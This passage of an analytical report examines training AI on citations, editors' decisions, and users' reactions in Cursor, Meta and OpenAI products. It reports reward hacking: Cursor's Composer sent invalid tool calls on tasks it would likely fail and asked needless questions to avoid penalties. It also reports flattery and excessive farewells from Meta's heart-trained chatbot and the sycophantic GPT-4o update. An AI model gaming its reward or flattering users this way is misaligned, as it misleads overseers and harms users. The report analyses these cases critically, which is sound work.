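OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without this training. The 1.1-point gap between it and the trained judge is too small to mean much with 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 may have done well because general models already learn much of the same judgement from ordinary text, which includes reviews, surveys and arguments about which research matters. Or it may have read about these particular papers and remembered which ones became famous. It did best in computer science, where it beat the trained judge by 4 points, but computer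 science papers may also get the most discussion online.

Papers published after a model's training can separate the two explanations. Tong and colleagues report a score on papers from 2025 for the smaller model, but not for GPT-5.4. Before any training on citations, the smaller model was right on 69.6 per cent of pairs published after its release, almost the same as on older papers, so memory cannot explain most of its success. Citation training raised that figure to 81.4 per cent, so the model learned something from citations that it had not learned from text. A more capable general model may gain less from the same training.

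### Proposing ideas

A model that judges ideas can also be used to train another model to produce them. Tong and colleagues gave a second model the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and had it propose eight follow-up ideas. A smaller version of the citation judge, with 4 billion parameters, then compared every pair of ideas. Each idea's reward was its share of wins, so an idea that won six of its seven comparisons received 6/7. They trained the second model on 4,000 papers from the first seven months of 2025.

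The researchers asked three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whether the trained or the untrained model had proposed the idea that would get more citations, and took the majority vote. The larger trained model won 81.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model without citation training to reward ideas during training, the resulting ideas still won 73 per cent of the time. So most of the improvement came from rewarding ideas that a language model liked, and a smaller part came from citations.

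No person judged the ideas or carried them out. The three models' choices had matched citation counts on 84.4 per cent of real pairs, which is some reason to trust them. But an idea that a model has written to score well with one AI judge may score well with others for the same superficial reasons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges can overlook substance when style differs.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared AI judges' ratings of research ideas with later publications. Jiang had a system propose ideas using only the literature before a cut-off date, then looked for matching papers from the next 30 months and scored each idea by those papers' citations and acceptance at publication venues. Ideas from a version of the system that looked up existing papers scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from a version that did not, while an AI judge found no significant difference between the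 two. Ideas that AI judges considered more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. The measure is biased against excellent ideas that nobody else pursued, since they would have no matching papers. Still, it gives reason to doubt that AI judges' approval predicts impact.

### Fame, fashion and broad topics

Researchers cite papers for reasons other than quality. Famous authors get more citations for similar work, papers on broad topics have more potential readers, and people who adopt a fashionable method cite the paper that introduced it. A judge trained on citations could learn to recognise these advantages. In one example from Tong and colleagues, their judge correctly prefers a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, and the reasons it gives are the generality of the topic and how long interest in it is likely to last. Those are sensible reasons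 to expect more citations, but they have little to do with whether the work is good.

Pairing papers by subfield and date removes some of these advantages, and the judge never sees authors' names. Tong and colleagues also tested the effect of citation training on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor, and on 245 pairs with closely related topics. It improved accuracy on these pairs by 8.3 to 11.8 points. On the main test, the gain was 13 points for the larger judge and 19 for the smaller one. Fame and topic may therefore explain part of what the judges learned, but not all of it.

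Neither test controls for fashion. The main difference between two papers by the same professor on the same topic can be that one uses a method others are about to adopt. The papers from 2025 also had only 7 to 19 months to collect citations, which favours work that catches on quickly. Hume used a much longer test, noting that Homer had pleased readers in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later.

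The results on reviewers' scores answer the objection better, because reviewers judge a paper before it has collected many citations. But the researchers dropped papers on which reviewers disagreed and kept only the highest- and lowest-rated tenths of the rest. The typical pair was 6.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, so the judge only had to distinguish highly rated papers from poorly rated ones. The judge also predicted online attention almost as well, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that online attention is not a measure of quality.

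Reviewers' records can supply narrower labels than an overall score. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses ICLR reviewers' soundness scores to label 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions. These labels concern whether a method would work, so they reflect popularity less than citation counts do.

Experts' considered preferences appear to be harder to predict than citations. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that people agree with these verdicts 77 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time. The test is small, and its pairs may be more closely matched than pairs chosen for large gaps in citations. But it measures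 experts' preferences after they have discussed their disagreements with colleagues, which citation counts don't record.

### Learning from editors' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on author networks and journal prestige. They prefer to learn from the journal's earlier decision to accept the paper. Experts sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. The researchers then reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but left out its methods, results, authors and journal, and trained models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch.

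The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In management, Gong and colleagues also asked people to judge 120 pitches. The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading general models, average | 31.1% |
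| Experts, individual average | 36.2% |
| Experts, majority vote on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
| 30-billion-parameter model trained on papers from 2015–2020 | 46.7% |
| The same model trained on recent papers | 58.3% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage. The model had learned from 4,479 pitches in the same format with the answers attached, while each expert saw eight pitches and no answers. The correct answer was the tier of the journal that accepted the paper, so an expert who thought a top journal had made a mistake would lose a point for saying so. The result shows that the model is better than individual editors at predicting from a short pitch what journals accept, but it doesn't settle whether the model is a better judge of research.

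The general models did poorly at sorting pitches into four tiers, but GPT-4.1 was better at comparing them. Shown two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, it was right 76 per cent of the time before training and 84.3 per cent after. It could already rank pitches fairly well, as GPT-5.4 could rank papers by citations, so much of what training added on the four-tier test was probably knowledge of where journals set the boundaries between tiers. The experts likewise showed almost no agreement on exact tiers (a kappa of 0.047) but moderate agreement on which pitches were better.

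The models may be relying partly on superficial clues, such as a journal's favourite phrases. Gong and colleagues argue that they cannot be, because untrained models would then have detected the clues too, but some clues may be detectable only by a model trained on thousands of the journal's articles. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55 to 49.2 per cent, but that of the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5 to 33.3. It seems that the smaller model learned a good deal about wording and the larger one learned more about ideas.

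The models learned more from verdicts than from rules, Hume's two standards. The general models did little better than guessing, even with instructions that experts helped to write and that included criteria for originality and usefulness. A model trained to reason before choosing a tier scored 40.3 per cent, well below one trained directly on examples. One possible explanation is that editors use standards they cannot fully put into words. A simpler one is that written criteria do not specify which journals count as top tier.

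The training itself was cheap. For all eight fields, it cost about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a single specialised processor.

### One researcher's taste

A joint verdict leaves out how the judges differ. Hume accepted some of these differences. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could decide between such preferences. Two projects from 2026 try to learn the taste of individual researchers.

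In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality. It predicts which of two proposals a researcher will prefer from a weighted sum of the differences between their scores, plus some conditional rules. The system first learned weights and rules for a general taste from AI judges that could see how the research had turned out. Each researcher then compared 15 pairs of proposals, and the system adjusted the weights and added rules to fit that person.

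On ten further pairs per researcher, the general taste scored 0.680 and the personal version 0.693, on a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more. With 70 test pairs in all, the difference is about one choice. The starting point mattered more. When Fan and colleagues personalised the citation judge of Tong and colleagues in the same way, it scored 0.644.

The average doesn't show how much individual researchers disagreed, however. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, so any prediction based on a single community taste must be wrong about one of them each time. In a live trial with 20 researchers, the personalised system also did better than a language model that simply read each person's past choices. When the two rankings differed and the researchers showed more interest in one proposal than the other, they favoured the personalised system's choice 68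 per cent of the time.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected far more data from fewer people. Two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and three AI models rated the same ideas. The team trained a separate reward model on each set of ratings and tested how well each one predicted the researchers' choices between ideas they had rated differently.

| | Trained on own ratings | Trained on the other researcher's ratings | Trained on an AI model's ratings |
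|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher's choices | 77% | 75% | 54–67% |
| Second researcher's choices | 80% | 75% | 46–62% |

The two researchers had similar tastes, since a reward model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's nearly as well as a model trained on the other's own ratings. The AI models' ratings were much less useful. Part of that gap may come from differences in method, since the AI models gave each idea seven separate scores and their reward models also received a literature review. But Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 closely resembled each other, with a reward model trained on either one predicting the other's choices about 91 per cent of the time.

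Gu and colleagues then trained a small model to propose ideas for each researcher. The two researchers preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. This is weak evidence, because choosing at random would produce results at least that good about 10 and 29 per cent of the time. Neither researcher compared ideas tailored to them with ideas tailored to the other. Gu and colleagues note that finding out whether the ideas have scientific impact would require carrying them out.

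The community's taste therefore predicts a good part of an individual's taste, and it is free to collect. The rest has to come from the individual, and both projects got it by asking. That is explicit curation, though 15 comparisons is a small amount.

### If experts stop judging

These experiments are good evidence that AI systems can learn some expert judgement without developers hiring experts. They are much weaker evidence that behaviour can replace judgement, because citations and acceptances are mostly deliberate acts. Universities, journals and volunteers supply the time those acts take, so it does not appear in the developer's budget.

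The supply of editors' decisions also has to continue. In the management experiment, the model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 was 11.6 points less accurate on new papers than the one trained on recent papers. It had about a quarter less training data, but it also labelled about 50 per cent too many pitches "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals having become more selective. They conclude that such models need regular retraining on current decisions. If editors stopped making those decisions, a model could keep applying the old standard with nothing to show that it was out of date.

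More likely, experts will keep making the decisions but use AI to help them. Gong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Russo Latona and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted peer reviews raised papers' scores and their chances of acceptance. Tong and colleagues used reviewers' scores from as late as 2026, so some probably came from reviews that AI helped to write. If AI models share a taste that differs from researchers', as the ratings in TIGER suggest, the public record will gradually reflect that taste too.

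The usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model agrees with editors' independent decisions 80 per cent of the time, and editors then start copying its answer in half of all cases. The model now matches every copied decision and 80 per cent of the rest, so its measured accuracy rises to 90 per cent, although its judgement is no better and the record contains half as many independent decisions. Retraining on that record would reinforce the model's mistakes. It could also narrow what gets published, as repeated selection does in theory. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained on journals' decisions may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant ideas.

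They propose that such models sort submissions, with the most confident predictions accepted without review and people judging the uncertain ones. The models' most confident tenth of predictions were right about 95 per cent of the time. But nobody would then independently judge the easy cases, so a change in what experts consider excellent might go unnoticed there. A journal could guard against this by having editors judge a random sample of submissions without help from AI. This would be explicit curation again, because the editors would be judging papers partly to keep a model accurate, and somebody would have to pay them or persuade them to volunteer.

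## Deployed products: coding assistants and chatbots trained on their users' reactions

A company with a popular product constantly gets new reactions from its users without paying for them. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, have each described training models on these reactions and then giving the new models to their users. These cases involve far more people than the laboratory experiments, and most of them were using a product for their own purposes. To measure the effect, the companies ran A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version of a model while others keep the old one.

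### Cursor's autocomplete

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts the next change to the code whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The editor may show this prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer presses the key to get the code, so an acceptance is an implicit signal.

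Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so a good autocomplete must sometimes show nothing. GitHub's Copilot once used a separate filter for this, which Parth Thakkar examined in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to withhold suggestions, by assigning a reward to each outcome.

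In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 and a rejected one loses 0.25, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion exactly a quarter of the time, each acceptance is cancelled out by three rejections, and training leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.

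Someone has to choose the 25 per cent threshold. Choosing it assumes that the benefit of an accepted suggestion is three times the harm of a rejected one. Nobody can check this from the log, because it doesn't record how much an interruption bothered the programmer.

The simple reward also favours trivial suggestions. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95 per cent of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40 per cent of the time gets 0.15, although it saves far more work. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, presumably for this reason.

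The method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions. Once training has changed the model, the old log only records reactions to the previous version. Cursor therefore releases the changed model, collects new reactions and trains again. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. For this kind of training, a large archive of past behaviour is less useful than constant access to users.

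The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if they used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. They would get about as much help with fewer interruptions, provided that the accepted suggestions were as useful as before, which Jain does not test. He reports no faults in the reward.

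Jain contrasts this approach with other companies' use of paid labellers. Tab is the clearest case here of usage data replacing paid labelling, since nobody has to rate individual suggestions. But the method also suits Tab's task unusually well. Tab is meant to predict what the programmer will do next, so the programmer's next action is close to the correct answer.

### Cursor's coding agent

Composer, another of Cursor's models, handles longer tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor had extended the method to Composer. The company converts users' responses into a reward that depends partly on whether the agent's edits stay in the code. It also tracks whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

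Most training for coding models such as Cursor's Composer takes place in simulated coding environments. Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who gives the instructions is much harder, so Cursor wanted to learn from real users. For Composer, usage data therefore mainly made up for the lack of a realistic simulated user. Jackson and colleagues do not compare this data with paid ratings.

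Cursor starts each round of training with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model. It turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and runs tests, including its own benchmark, to check that the new version is no worse than the current one. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. A round takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

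In A/B tests, Composer's edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues do not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If half of all edits had persisted before and the 2.28 per cent is a relative change, about 51 per cent would persist afterwards. The first two measures resemble what the training rewards, so they show that the method can change what it targets, but not whether the programs were better.

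Composer also learned to exploit two faults in the reward. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to send invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and Composer has a 30 per cent chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor removed this advantage by counting invalid calls as failures.

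The second fault was that Composer learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making a risky edit, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. Staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses that contained edits would have dropped sharply.

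Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users won't put up with cheating because they have work to do, which they say makes each attempt to exploit the reward essentially "a bug report".

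Their argument is conditional on the reward capturing what users want, and in both cases it did not. Users whose tasks failed after a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance had no effect on training. Staff noticed the excessive questions because they were tracking how often Composer edited code and had some idea of how often it should. Real users do make some cheating visible, as the argument claims, but only if it bothers them and someone is looking at the right measure.

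### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this an implicit signal, though under this report's definition it is a user rating. About 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart.

Han and colleagues write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes". They then looked for evidence that hearts were a sensible choice. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, after allowing for how much they had used the chatbot that day. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up.

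This is weak support for training on hearts. People who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, even if their hearts don't show which answers were good. Ten percentage points is also a huge change when only one message in a thousand gets a heart. If the share means hearts per message and the relation is causal, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.128 per cent would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent.

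To train on hearts, the researchers built a reward model that predicts whether an answer will receive one. They trained it on a million examples, and made 10 per cent of these examples with hearts so that it had enough to learn from. They then tested whether its scores could predict how a new version of the chatbot would affect hearts. For each of ten versions, they compared the reward model's average score on the same 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts during live tests. The correlation was 0.95. Unlike the reward model based on mouse movements, this one can score an answer before any user has read it, so Meta could use it to screen new versions before release.

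However, Meta had not trained any of those ten versions directly to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show whether such training would lead to reward hacking.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. All three learned from a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The versions differed only in the weight given to users' heart reactions. During training, each version wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that the relevant reward model scored highest. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from users.

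| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 in one case and 1,280 in the other. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many of them.

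Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which only differences between scores have meaning. If the scores follow that formula, a gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This loss is noticeable, though moderate, and it conflicts with the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose by up to 28 per cent while the models maintained helpfulness and safety.

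The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores, since people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this bias.

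The version with the largest weight on hearts also said goodbye too often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user greeted the chatbot in the middle of a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting. It also kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned to predict more hearts for farewells, although much of the link was probably due to both occurring at the end of conversations. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

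The researchers found this by reading conversations, and they warn that reading by hand cannot cover a large product. The problem was also harder to correct than the one with Composer's reward, because users really did leave hearts on cheerful farewells, so there was no simple miscount to fix. Han and colleagues limited the damage by giving hearts less weight, and suggest that future models count hearts only when an answer is also helpful. That rule would need a separate measure of helpfulness, and theirs came from annotators.

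### Why a later Meta project relied on annotators

Meta also runs a service on which people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. Meta aimed to increase engagement, which it measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person uses the service, and depth is how much people use it if they use it at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth.

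Nie and colleagues defined success by users' behaviour, but their main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict five user reactions, including a thumbs-up, a heart and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for writing again mostly agreed with the annotators about which versions were better, but the team found predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

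Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above such questions. Composer had the opposite fault, but the cause was similar: both rewards treated questions differently from the responses that followed them. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The balance of good and bad reactions differed between romantic role play and image requests, so a reward model could do well by identifying the kind of conversation without judging the answer. The reward model also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy earlier.

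In each case, the user's reaction depended on something other than the answer. Annotators' judgments had fewer of these problems because they compared two answers to the same message. The team could also discard pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. It still used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again, but only to help choose which candidate answers to use as training examples.

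Training on annotators' judgements also went wrong. The reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from users, but on only 43.7 per cent of conversations from inside the company. With real users, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Version 12 also used too many emojis. Training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and the team has since treated a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

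The judgements also had to be recent. A reward model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 correctly predicted 55 per cent of those in the December batch, which annotators made while chatting with the characters. That is barely better than guessing. After training on the December batch, the model predicted 67 per cent correctly.

In this project, people judged individual answers, while users' behaviour determined whether a new version counted as an improvement. But Meta itself chose engagement as the goal, and a rise in engagement does not show that people benefited from spending more time with the characters.

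### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. When training the update, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to its existing rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

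OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8. The frank answer still scores higher if a thumbs reward adds 0.12 more to the flattering one, or if another change favours flattery by 0.10. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.02, a problem that testing each change alone would not reveal.

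The update's results on the company's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, were generally good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. Four of them said that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. The update therefore did well on an implicit signal, daily return, as well as on stated preferences.

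OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. It calls these sessions "vibe checks" and says they involve some judgement and taste. Some of these testers said the new version felt slightly off. The company weighed this against the favourable test results and decided to release the update, which reached all users on 25 April 2025.

The new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Complaints began immediately. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed its standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version. Users' public complaints had helped to expose the fault after the A/B test had favoured the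 new model.

OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Since the testers had not identified the fault either, this is not clear evidence that trained taste works better than usage data. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a channel in the company's messaging system to discuss this sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. If the journalists' sources are right, people recognised the fault before release and the company gave more weight to its metrics.

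Either way, the testers' unease was better evidence than the A/B test in this case. But the reliability of such unease is unclear without knowing how often testers dislike a model that turns out to be fine. OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy once it had decided to look for it, because Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

The thumbs reward also cannot explain all of ChatGPT's flattery, because OpenAI introduced this additional reward only in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. However, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions thumbs data as a usual part of shaping its models, so the March version may have learned from them in some other way.

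### OpenAI's use of feedback since then

OpenAI kept training on user feedback. In its first statement, it blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later explanation, it promised tests for sycophancy and an optional trial phase for users who want to comment before a release. It also committed to blocking a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. If OpenAI keeps this commitment, a tester's judgement can overrule users' measured reactions.

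Measuring long-term satisfaction avoids some of the problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A person who enjoyed a flattering answer may regret it later, and a measurement taken after a month could capture that regret. But a company still needs a way to measure satisfaction, and return visits are a doubtful one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed these people, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, frequent visits don't show that the product is serving a person well.

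Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 of them. Their reactions would hardly affect the average, and some might rate the chatbot highly, as the vulnerable simulated users did in the laboratory.

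GPT-5 agreed with users less readily, and some complained that it was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with people, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman, under growing pressure from Google, declared a "code red" in December and wanted to pause side projects for eight weeks. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI to top LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' choices between two models' answers. Tangermann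 interprets this as a move away from vetting by human professionals. The quoted phrase doesn't establish that, since a company can make better use of users' reactions and still employ people to check the results. But it does show that OpenAI's leadership still wanted to learn from users after a sycophancy scandal.

### Code and conversation

Training on users' reactions went better for Cursor than for Meta's and OpenAI's chatbots. One likely reason is that programmers find out sooner whether the output was good. A programmer can often see at a glance that a suggested line is wrong, and can run a longer piece of code to see whether it works. Cursor's model, Composer, typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may not know for months whether the advice was good, and is unlikely to go back then and change their rating.

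In programming, what pleases users is also closer to what helps them. A coding assistant has fewer ways to satisfy users without doing the work, because compliments don't fix broken code. In a personal conversation, a warm, flattering answer can please someone without helping them. Through training, Composer learned to exploit mistakes in how Cursor calculated the reward by making broken tool calls and asking needless questions, which did nothing for its users. The chatbots learned to give farewells and praise that many users liked. Cursor could correct its calculation, but Meta and OpenAI had to decide that some of what users liked should count for less.

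The distinction only roughly matches the one between code and conversation. A security flaw can stay in a program for years, and the edit that introduced it would count as one that persisted. The flaw may harm the program's customers or the next programmer to work on it, whose reactions never reach the training data. But someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can test it in seconds. Usage data should work best when the person who asks for the output soon finds out whether it is good and is the one harmed if it isn't.

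By that standard, coding assistants may become harder to train this way as they take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often, perhaps only every few hours, but more informatively, because they will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. That is plausible if users examine the result. But a programmer who receives several thousand lines of code may check only that the program runs, just as users may keep a draft only because revising it takes effort. The developer would then have fewer reactions, and each would cover more work that nobody had looked at.

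The three companies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with code. Cursor relied on what people did, while Meta and OpenAI trained on feedback that people gave by pressing buttons. Cursor released new versions every few hours and could correct a fault quickly, whereas OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Programmers at work may also be more critical than people chatting for pleasure. Three cases are too few to show how much each difference contributed. OpenAI's experience suggests that training on behaviour instead of buttons would not have been enough, since the flattering model also did better on daily return visits.

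Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Cursor sells the products it describes, and it had already fixed the two faults it chose to publish. Meta withheld the reaction rates behind its correlation of 0.95. OpenAI published its account under heavy public criticism, and the journalists' version relies partly on anonymous employees. All of these accounts would omit failures that no one noticed or that a company preferred not to discuss.

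None of the companies reports the comparison that would answer the question most directly, which is to train one copy of a model on users' reactions and another on paid judgements, from the same starting point and at the same cost. The two copies would then be compared on a later outcome that neither had trained on, such as the number of faults found in the code after six months. For a companion chatbot, people would first have to agree on what that outcome should be.

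## Recommender systems: the longest record of learning from behaviour

Companies have trained chatbots on users' reactions for only a few years, which is too short to show where the practice leads. Recommender systems are the closest precedent. Over about two decades, video sites and social networks came to rely less on what people said they liked and more on what they clicked and watched. Netflix and YouTube both later asked their users new questions, for reasons that also matter to chatbot developers.

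### From star ratings to viewing

When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, it could not see what members watched. Its main evidence that someone had watched a film was a star rating from one to five, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015). The company's recommender predicted how many stars a member would give each title, and in 2006 Netflix announced a $1 million prize for better predictions. After moving to streaming, it also used what members played, browsed and searched for, according to Amatriain in *Big & Personal*.

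Netflix had at one point collected more than 10 billion star ratings, but it found them less useful than viewing records. Variety reported in 2017 that members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, yet watched the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, said ratings had become less important because "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". The ratings may have been accurate, since a member can think the documentary is better and still choose the comedy after a day at work. But Netflix wanted to know what people would watch that evening, and their past viewing was a better guide to that.

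Netflix compared versions of its recommender in A/B tests lasting two to six months, measuring how much members watched and how many cancelled. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked there, argue that because subscribers can easily leave, increasing revenue is roughly the same as increasing the value members get. They estimate that personalisation and recommendations save the company more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. This is Netflix's own estimate. It also covers years of work on recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from using behaviour instead of ratings.

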